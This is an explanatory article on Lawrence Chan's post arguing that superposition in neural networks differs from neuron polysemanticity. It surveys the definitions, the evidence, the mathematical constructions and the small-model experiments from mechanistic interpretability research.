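# Lawrence Chan's "Superposition is not 'just' neuron polysemanticity"

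## What the post says and the two ideas it separates

Polysemanticity and superposition are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can activate strongly for several concepts that seem unrelated. Superposition is one explanation, in which the network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) argued that people in the field were conflating the two and losing time as a result.

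Chan published the post on 26 April 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites for AI safety research. It took him about 12 hours, and he described it as a failed experiment in writing short, unpolished research notes. According to his Alignment Forum profile, *Lawrence Chan*, he had left METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it was still called ARC Evals, and he rejoined in August 2024. In between, he worked on mechanistic interpretability and stayed involved with the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. METR's staff page, *Lawrence Chan*, also lists earlier interpretability research at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and doctoral study at UC Berkeley.

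Chan wrote that many researchers and grantmakers treated superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, which sometimes led to confused research proposals. He estimated that he had lost hours to this confusion as a grantmaker, and dozens if not hundreds of hours as a researcher through his own muddled thinking. He found it much harder to estimate how many good projects nobody had funded, or even thought of, because of it. In the LessWrong comments, he added that he wrote the post because of two interactions with people who assumed that superposition was just polysemanticity.

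### Neurons, features and directions

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of $d$ numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. The list is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space, and each neuron is one coordinate axis of that space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The field has not agreed on a stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as one. It could be any property that humans understand, but a network might represent something about protein chemistry that they don't understand yet. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably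 dedicate a neuron, which is the definition they had in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Chan offered no definition and knew of no good one. The lack of a definition matters because "several unrelated concepts" and "more features than dimensions" both require counting features.

Most work on superposition assumes that networks represent features linearly. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the length along that direction gives the feature's strength. With $n$ features of strengths $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the activation vector is

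$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

Only this last step has to be linear. The strengths themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

The formula doesn't require the directions to lie along the neuron axes, and in some parts of a network there is no reason to expect them to. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If all of them are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$ and the next weights by $M^{-1}$, the coordinates change entirely but the model's computation stays the same. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Rotating the axes of such a layer changes what it computes, so its axes form a privileged basis. Training then has some tendency to line features up with neurons, but the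 features often end up elsewhere.

### The evidence that neurons are polysemantic

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows some typical cases. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and some prepositions.

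Neuroscientists were discussing polysemantic neurons in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton considered the possibility of them in artificial networks in 1981. Chan cites evidence from roughly the decade before his post. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Chan claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models beyond toy size has found polysemantic ones.

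Chan cites *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. They then scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) got an explanation that captured more than half the variance.

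A neuron can lack a good short explanation because it has several unrelated meanings, because it has no discernible meaning, or because GPT-4 missed its meaning, so this result doesn't show that 98.3% of neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI reported at the time that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, so the labeller accounts for some of the failures. The 1.7% figure is also doubtful, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the same labels and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the labels named.

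The usual method of looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions showed coherent patterns among their top examples about as often as trained neurons did. Such patterns are therefore weak evidence about how a network stores anything. Still, the observation that one neuron can respond to several concepts has held up well enough for newer tools to start from it. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that activate a neuron as a mixture of $K$ groups, one per concept, and looks for the best explanation of each group separately. This procedure works the same way whether the concepts share a neuron because of superposition or for some other reason.

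### What superposition claims

In Chan's sense, superposition is the linear representation of more features than the activation space has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that this is why neurons in real networks are polysemantic. Two subclaims set it apart from other explanations:

- features correspond to directions in activation space, at least approximately;
- there are more of them than dimensions, so $n > d$.

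Chan gives the example of a layer of width 10,000 in a world with 10 million features. If the network represents only 10 of them, $n$ is far below $d$, and one can hope to find a linear transformation of the activations that reads off all 10, however badly they line up with the neurons. If it represents 1 million, there are 100 features per dimension, and no change of axes can give each feature its own axis, because a 10,000-dimensional space has only 10,000 axes.

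A million directions can fit because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, even though they can't all be exactly perpendicular. Each feature then causes a small error, called interference, when the network reads other features whose directions overlap with its own. If the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input, the total interference stays small and the network can gain more from the additional features than it loses.

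Which tools could work depends on whether a layer has 10 features or 1 million. Chan kept hearing, especially from junior researchers but also from some very senior ones, that some existing idea from neuroscience or older machine learning would "solve superposition". One of his examples is disentangled representation learning, which tries to separate the factors behind a dataset and almost always assumes far fewer factors than the model has dimensions. It could work on the layer with 10 features, but its assumption is false for the layer with 1 million. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about principal component analysis and its relatives, which return at most $d$ directions and so can't identify more than $d$ features.

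This is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each learned direction, together with its activation, is called a latent. A latent may correspond to a feature, but does not have to.

### Why the implication runs one way

Superposition guarantees that at least one neuron responds to multiple features, because there are more features than neurons ($n > d$) and each feature's direction has a nonzero coordinate, positive or negative, on at least one neuron. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, the average neuron must respond to at least 100 features. This doesn't show that the responses are strong or that the features are unrelated, but with 100 features per neuron, it would be surprising if all the responses were weak or all the features were related.

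The reverse implication fails, and two neurons are enough to show it. Take two features with strengths $a$ and $b$. If each lies on its own neuron axis, neuron 1 reads $a$, neuron 2 reads $b$, and both neurons have a single meaning. Now turn the two directions by 45 degrees, an example that Shi and colleagues use:

$$w_a = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1), \qquad w_b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(-1,\ 1).$$

Neuron 1 now carries $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and neuron 2 carries $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. For an input with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activations are about 1.41 and 2.83. Both neurons depend on both features, so a researcher who looked at neuron 2 alone would see it fire for two unrelated things. The feature directions are still at right angles, so both features can be recovered exactly, at any strength and even when both are active. In this example, turning back by 45 degrees gives $(1.41 + 2.83)/\sqrt{2} = 3$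 for $a$ and $(2.83 - 1.41)/\sqrt{2} = 1$ for $b$. The features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in a two-dimensional space.

Neuron 1 goes *down* when $b$ goes up, because two directions at right angles can't both have positive coordinates on both neurons. The example therefore works best for activations that can take either sign, which rules out the output of a ReLU. To adapt it to ReLU layers, let $w_a = (1,\ 0.5)$ and $w_b = (0.5,\ 1)$. Both neurons now respond positively to both features, the same input gives activations of 3.5 and 2.5, and solving two equations in two unknowns returns 3 and 1. The directions are no longer at right angles, so recovering the features takes a general linear map instead of a rotation.

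Whether the modified pair is in superposition also depends on which formal definition is used. Write $W$ for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if $W^\top W$ is not invertible, which is always the case when $n > d$. For the modified pair, $W^\top W$ is invertible, so there is no superposition. Chan's comparison of the number of features with the number of dimensions gives the same result. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition on which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read every feature to a set accuracy. The modified pair meets both conditions, so it is in superposition under this definition. Shi and colleagues use a separate measure, the number of readable features per dimension, to identify superposition in Chan's sense, where that number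 exceeds one. Under all of these definitions, the 45-degree rotation has no superposition, although its neurons are polysemantic.

### Earlier statements of the distinction

Chan acknowledged that the distinction was not new in 2024. Elhage and colleagues had kept the terms apart two years earlier. They treated polysemanticity as something observed in real networks, and their best check on the toy models was whether the predictions fit those observations. They also noted that polysemanticity can arise just because features don't line up with neurons, whereas superposition makes it inevitable. Black and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that superposition is "related to, but not the same as polysemanticity" and may cause some of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice. In an entry Chan quotes from the glossary *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, Neel Nanda wrote that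 superposition implies polysemanticity but not the other way round, since an interpretable basis could exist that isn't the standard one. The written sources were mostly clear, but people confused the two ideas in conversations and proposals.

The word "superposition" probably adds to the confusion. Jason Gross, who commented on Chan's draft, pointed out that in quantum mechanics a superposition is a state that doesn't line up with what one can observe. For example, a particle can be in an equal mixture of spin up and spin down, written as the vector $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1)$. This is the direction $w_a$ from the rotation above. A physicist would call the rotated features superposed, and in that sense superposition is more or less the same as polysemanticity and doesn't require more features than dimensions. Black and colleagues had noticed the same conflict and suggested "aliasing" as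 a closer match for what interpretability researchers mean. In signal processing, aliasing is when quantities can't be told apart because there are too few measurements.

### The alternatives, and what Chan concedes

Chan describes three kinds of polysemanticity without superposition: features on orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons (which can happen by accident of training, or because the computation itself mixes them), features that the network represents nonlinearly, and dense codes that don't break down into meaningful features. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a neuron might also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who knows little thermodynamics might see a direction that tracks entropy rise both with temperature and when two gases mix, and conclude that it is polysemantic. Chan replied that he had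 been counting such cases under computations that mix "natural" features, but agreed that the commenter's description captured the central issue better.

Chan claims less for these alternatives than the title might suggest. He writes that the post's argument is, in a sense, semantic rather than scientific. He had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and no clear idea of what one would involve. He also thought that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity observed. The size of that fraction was unknown in 2024, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

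## What mathematical constructions show

These contributions are hard to measure in a trained network, partly because nobody knows all its features. In a mathematical construction, the author chooses the features and the weights, so anyone can check whether a layer has superposition, polysemanticity or both.

### Room for many directions

Chan's layer of width 10,000 can hold a million features only if a million nearly perpendicular directions fit into it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the width $d$, and that random corners of a hypercube are generally close enough to perpendicular.

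To see why, make each of $n$ directions a list of $d$ random signs, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ so that its length is 1. The overlap of two such directions is

$$w_i \cdot w_j = \frac{1}{d}\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_d),$$

where $s_k$ is $+1$ if the two directions have the same sign in coordinate $k$ and $-1$ if they don't. This is the average of $d$ fair coin flips, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

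$$P\left(|w_i \cdot w_j| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of directions. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs, which is less than $n^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If $n \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, that probability is less than 1, so there is at least one choice of signs for which no pair overlaps too much.

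For $d = 10{,}000$ and overlaps of at most 0.1, the exponent is 25, and $e^{25}$ is about 70 billion. Doubling the width squares that number. For only a million directions, the same bound allows overlaps of at most about 0.074. Shi and colleagues also cite the Welch bound, which sets a lower limit on the largest overlap. Under this bound, any million directions in 10,000 dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least about 0.01.

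### Why the features also have to be sparse

Small overlaps are not enough, because they add up. Suppose a later layer reads feature $i$ by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction:

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

Interference with a feature is the sum of the contributions from other active features that overlap with it. For random directions, a typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 at $d = 10{,}000$. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so $k$ other active features of strength 1 typically add interference of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. At the same $d$, 100 active features give interference of 0.1, which leaves the feature easy to read, while 10,000 give interference of 1, as large as the feature. The typical interference depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist, so a layer can represent many more features if they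 are rarely active.

Some combinations of features cause much more interference than typical ones. Ten active features that each overlap with the target by 0.1, all with the same sign, add interference of 1. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove guarantees for both typical and worst-case combinations. Their features are either 0 or 1, and their readout is a linear map followed by a small negative bias and a ReLU, which sets small interference to zero. If the active features are random, this readout can identify them with high probability when up to about $d/\log n$ are active. If it has to work for every possible combination, the limit for the best-spread directions falls to about $\sqrt{d}$. For Chan's layer with a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100 active features, ignoring constants.

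They also give an example that places red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The three directions sum to zero, so a dark red with strengths $(1/3, 0, 0)$ lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, and no readout can distinguish them. If at most two of the three can be active, every point has only one possible colour, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white.

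Sparsity also restricts what can count as a feature. Chan gives the example of a library in which every book has a language and a genre. "Is in Hindi" and "is fantasy" can be sparse features because most books lack them, but "language" and "genre" can't be because every book has both. Splitting properties up in this way produces many features, so assuming that features are sparse already goes some way towards assuming that $n$ is large.

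### Two features in one dimension

With enough sparsity, superposition doesn't need a high-dimensional space at all. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and let

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

The two features have opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$. A ReLU readout estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$:

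| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | Estimate of $f_1$ | Estimate of $f_2$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p^2$ |

The estimates are wrong only in the last row, when the features cancel. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$. A feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so the readout explains

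$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of it. That is 89% at $p = 0.1$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$.

A linear readout does much worse. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, which explains exactly half of the variance however sparse the features are. When only $f_2$ is active, $h$ is $-1$ and the estimate of $f_1$ falls to $p - 0.5$, although the true value is 0. Unlike a linear map, the ReLU removes this error. A researcher who fitted a linear readout to this layer might conclude that the layer barely represents $f_1$.

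Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on $p$. The shared code has a total error of $2p^2$. A layer that stored $f_1$ perfectly and always guessed 0 for $f_2$ would have an error of $p$, so sharing is better if $p$ is below 1/2. If that layer instead guessed the average value of $f_2$, which is $p$, sharing would be better only if $p$ is below 1/3.

Chan calls features like these "ReLU-linear" because a linear map followed by a ReLU recovers them, but a linear map alone doesn't. The number of features that fit in $d$ dimensions depends on which overlaps are harmless. If overlaps must be exactly zero, at most $d$ directions fit. If negative overlaps are harmless, because the ReLU removes them, $2d$ directions fit, namely $d$ perpendicular axes and their opposites. If small positive overlaps are harmless too, the number grows exponentially with $d$. Many of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues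 have only a few dimensions, so their superposition comes from sparsity and the ReLU, not from the many nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. Training also penalises these models for any positive interference. Chan presumes that real networks learn to ignore interference if it is small enough. If so, these toy models may be wrong in an important way.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

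The rotation by 45 degrees already gave one example of polysemantic neurons without superposition, but nothing about it explained why a network would rotate its features. Chan's post has an example in which the task itself supplies the reason. The network has to approximate the product $xy$ of two independent inputs. A ReLU layer can't multiply directly, but it can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

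and approximate each square with straight-line pieces. The crudest approximation to a square is an absolute value, which takes two neurons because $|u| = \text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-u)$. Four neurons are therefore enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y),\quad \text{ReLU}(-x-y),\quad \text{ReLU}(x-y),\quad \text{ReLU}(y-x).$$

Adding the first two and subtracting the last two gives $|x+y| - |x-y|$. This roughly approximates $xy$, since it has the same sign and is zero whenever $x$ or $y$ is zero. Chan trained a four-neuron network on the task and got qualitatively similar results across random seeds, data distributions and training settings, although the approximation to the square varied with the data.

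At $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the four activations are 4, 0, 2 and 0. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that the first neuron responds to a large $x$ and also to a large $y$, and would call it polysemantic. But two perpendicular readouts of length 1 recover both inputs exactly:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1)\cdot(4,0,2,0) = 3, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,-1,1)\cdot(4,0,2,0) = 1.$$

This works for every $x$ and $y$, because $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$. Two more perpendicular directions complete the space: $\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1)$, which represents half of the stand-in for the product, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1)$, which represents the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$. The layer therefore represents four quantities along four perpendicular directions, without superposition.

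One can object that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the natural features here. Each neuron then has a single meaning, such as "the amount by which $x+y$ is above zero", and only seems polysemantic because of the researcher's choice of concepts. Chan has some sympathy for this view, and the LessWrong comment about a neuron that tracks entropy makes a similar point. If the objection is right, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which features the researcher chooses, but whether this layer has superposition does not, because there are two features either way.

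Chan thinks that computations of this kind explain some of the neurons that seem polysemantic, but not the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

### Memorised labels without features

Unlike the product example, Chan's most extreme alternative has no short list of features to recover. It comes from proofs about how much a network of a given size can represent, many of which rely on a trick called bit extraction. He cites a 2019 construction by Bartlett and colleagues that uses bit extraction to look up memorised labels.

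In a simplified version, a network has to memorise an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, for each of many data points. It stores the labels in groups of four, with each group forming the binary digits of one number. The labels 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875. To extract the first digit, the network checks whether the number is at least 0.5. Two ReLU neurons can do this by forming a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just below 0.5. The network then doubles the number and subtracts the first digit, which leaves 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. Repeating the procedure gives the remaining digits, 0, 1 and 1, and the network outputs the digit for the current data point.

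A neuron that holds the stored number has a value of 0.5 or higher for every group whose first label is 1. A researcher would see it respond strongly to data points that have nothing in common, and could reasonably call it polysemantic. Looking for feature directions wouldn't help, because the layer has no meaningful features unless one counts each of the exponentially many combinations of digits as a feature.

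With unlimited precision, a single neuron could store any number of labels, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how much a layer can hold. The claim that a network has "more features than dimensions" is therefore substantial only if something restricts how the network represents and reads those features. The linear part of Chan's definition provides such a restriction.

Chan thinks training is very unlikely to produce these constructions, because they often need weights that are exponentially large or small. To store 1,000 labels in one number, a network would need 1,000 binary digits of precision, but a standard 32-bit number has 24. He thinks a network might still use some kind of dense binary code, especially if it had to memorise a lot of uniformly distributed data. Jake Mendel, who commented on the draft, pointed out that no existing technique would cleanly distinguish such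 a code from other causes of polysemanticity.

### Computing with features in superposition

In the examples of superposition so far, networks only store features and read them back. Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, and superposition is only useful throughout a network if this can be done with fewer neurons than features. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni proposed a mathematical model of this in a forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. Chan then joined them to expand part of the post into a paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which makes one of the main arguments that superposition can support useful computation.

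The central task in the paper is to compute the logical AND of every pair among $n$ features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most $s$ are active at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons, each with a single meaning.

Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up the active ones and subtracts 1 before the ReLU, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. One reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

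Some illustrative numbers show why this works. Take 40,000 neurons, each of which reads any given feature with a probability of 5%, and an input with four active features. About 100 neurons read both members of any given pair. Their average output depends on how many members of the pair are active:

- If both are, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, and the two other active features raise the average to about 1.1.
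- If only one is, it cancels against the subtracted 1, and the three other active features produce an average of about 0.15.
- If neither is, a neuron fires only if its subset contains at least two of the four active features, and the average is about 0.01.

A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the others on typical inputs. The layer represents 499,500 ANDs in 40,000 dimensions, so it has superposition in Chan's sense. Its neurons are also polysemantic, since each takes input from about 50 features and contributes to the ANDs of about 1,225 pairs.

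The paper's stricter standard for reading features requires a single linear readout to give each feature's value to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input, while the ReLU-linear definition requires only a small average error after the ReLU. The stricter standard matters when later layers have to use the results. Linear separability alone is not enough for this, because the margin between inputs with and without a feature can be arbitrarily small. The paper gives an example of two linearly separable features whose AND no single ReLU layer can make linearly separable.

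If the number of active features is fixed and each input feature arrives on its own axis, the construction needs a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$, multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the inputs are already in superposition, the paper's theorem gives a width of roughly $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$. The paper's abstract gives a larger width, $n^{2/3}$. A further result has the same width as the abstract and covers chaining many layers of logic gates, with extra layers in between to remove accumulated errors.

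These results describe growth for very large $n$ and aren't estimates of practical sizes. The first bound raises the logarithm to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million features.

Computing features also requires a much larger network than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing $m$ output features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. Ignoring constants, this allows a layer of width 10,000 to compute about 10 million features, whereas 70 billion directions fit in the same space.

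The all-pairs construction is consistent with this limit, even though it computes about $n^2/2$ outputs with only about $\sqrt{n}$ neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any requested list of ANDs, in any order, by changing only its parameters. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, and a network for one fixed task can be smaller.

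All of these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Training starts from random weights and makes small changes that reduce the error, so it can settle on a less efficient solution. Hänni and colleagues offer some theoretical evidence that training could find weights that compute pairwise ANDs. They prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND to within a small error. The readout for two features adds the activations of the neurons on which their weights have the same sign, subtracts the activations of the others and rescales the result.

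This result also weakens a common kind of evidence. If a layer that has learned nothing already contains readable ANDs, finding an AND in a trained network's activations doesn't show that the network learned or uses it. The authors draw the same conclusion and suggest caution about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find are actually used by the model.

Small trained networks give mixed evidence on whether training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and it did so by sharing neurons among features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), however, reports dense circuits in a network trained on the all-pairs task, whereas in the construction each neuron connects to only a small share of the inputs. Another small network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation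 is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended term that mixed the inputs into the training targets. Removing that term eliminated the advantage.

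## What small trained networks show

Researchers can also choose the features and let training set the weights. If the network is small enough, they can inspect every weight to see how the network represents those features. Elhage and colleagues established this approach in 2022.

### More features as sparsity rises

The basic network of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $d$ numbers and expands it again:

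$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, which the network uses both to store each feature and to read it back. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

A network with two dimensions for five features stores more of them as they become sparser. If the features are dense, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stores more than two features, however sparse they are.

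The loss on inputs with a single active feature shows why opposite pairs come first. If that feature has strength 1, the loss summed over all such inputs is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the error from interference. A negative overlap adds no error here, so an opposite pair causes errors only when both of its features are active, as in the one-dimensional example. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps, but it weakens the feature itself.

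When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features mostly formed opposite pairs across a wide range of sparsity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) supports the general pattern with a calculation for independent, equally common features that are rarely active. In the limit where many features are active at once but make up a tiny share of the total, a layer that represents exactly $d$ features always gains more from representing a few more than it loses to interference.

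### From one feature per neuron to several

These networks have superposition, but they can't show whether it makes neurons polysemantic, because their hidden layer has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

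| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, sharing three features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, sharing five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, sharing six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5, sharing eight features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5, with a pair of neurons for each feature | 10 |

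Five neurons form exactly ten pairs. If each feature has a different pair, each neuron responds to four features.

This directly demonstrates that superposition can cause polysemantic neurons, and that such neurons can coexist with monosemantic ones in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues point out a significant weakness. The network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU is an obstacle. If that layer has a bias, training shifts every neuron into the positive range, where a ReLU does nothing. Their absolute-value network doesn't have this problem because it needs the ReLU to do its task. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks also shows what a nearly optimal network looks like, which may differ from what a single training run produces.

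### Correlated features

The features so far were independent, but real features often occur together, as fur and ears do in pictures of animals. Elhage and colleagues also trained a two-dimensional autoencoder on six features grouped into three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, but their strengths varied independently.

When the features were active on at most 5% of inputs, the network stored all six as a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another. When the features were active on 25% to 50% of inputs, the network stored three directions instead of six. For each pair of features $a$ and $b$, it kept $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and dropped $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, so it preserved the pair's total strength but not how that total was divided.

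*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites this experiment as an example of another way polysemanticity can arise without superposition. If two properties are strongly correlated, a network may use one neuron for a weighted combination of them. The correlation may be one humans don't notice, such as an artifact of the camera that took the pictures. Chan concedes that the experiment isn't a perfect match, because the autoencoder's hidden layer has no privileged basis and the three merged features still outnumber its two dimensions. The layer has spare room only if one counts "ReLU-linear" features, since two dimensions can hold four of those.

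*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used correlations from real text instead. Its features were 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them occurred in a chunk of Wikipedia text. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle and aligned words such as "Christmas" with the months they occur with. The presence of "December" then helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", so the interference between them is useful. Strong compression, or a penalty on large weights, made related words cluster. Superposition therefore doesn't always mix unrelated features, and a neuron in a layer like this might respond to many words that a researcher would group under one label.

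### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In all of these experiments there were more features than dimensions. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied the opposite case, with at least one neuron available for every feature. Their autoencoder resembles the one above, but it has no biases, and training adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with strength 1. The loss is

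$$L = \sum_i \left[\left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_{ik}|\right],$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Apart from constants, weights larger than

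$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - \|w_i\|^2}$$

grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature becomes better represented, $\|w_i\|^2$ approaches 1 and this threshold rises, which eliminates more and more weights until only one is left. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic. The winner is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

Two features have the same initial winner with probability $1/d$. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere and the larger weight wins. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative, the output ReLU removes it, and nothing pushes the features apart. This happens for each pair with probability $1/(2d)$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

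$$\frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2d} = \frac{n^2}{4d}.$$

For 256 features, this predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with widths between these two and found that the number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend and that the constant 1/4 was fairly accurate.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If the two features on a shared neuron are both active, their contributions cancel and the network misses both. The commenter predicted that if features were active independently, and not too rarely, polysemanticity would drop a lot, probably to zero. Lecomte agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate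 in most cases, but agreed that it would be good to test this by varying how often features co-occur.

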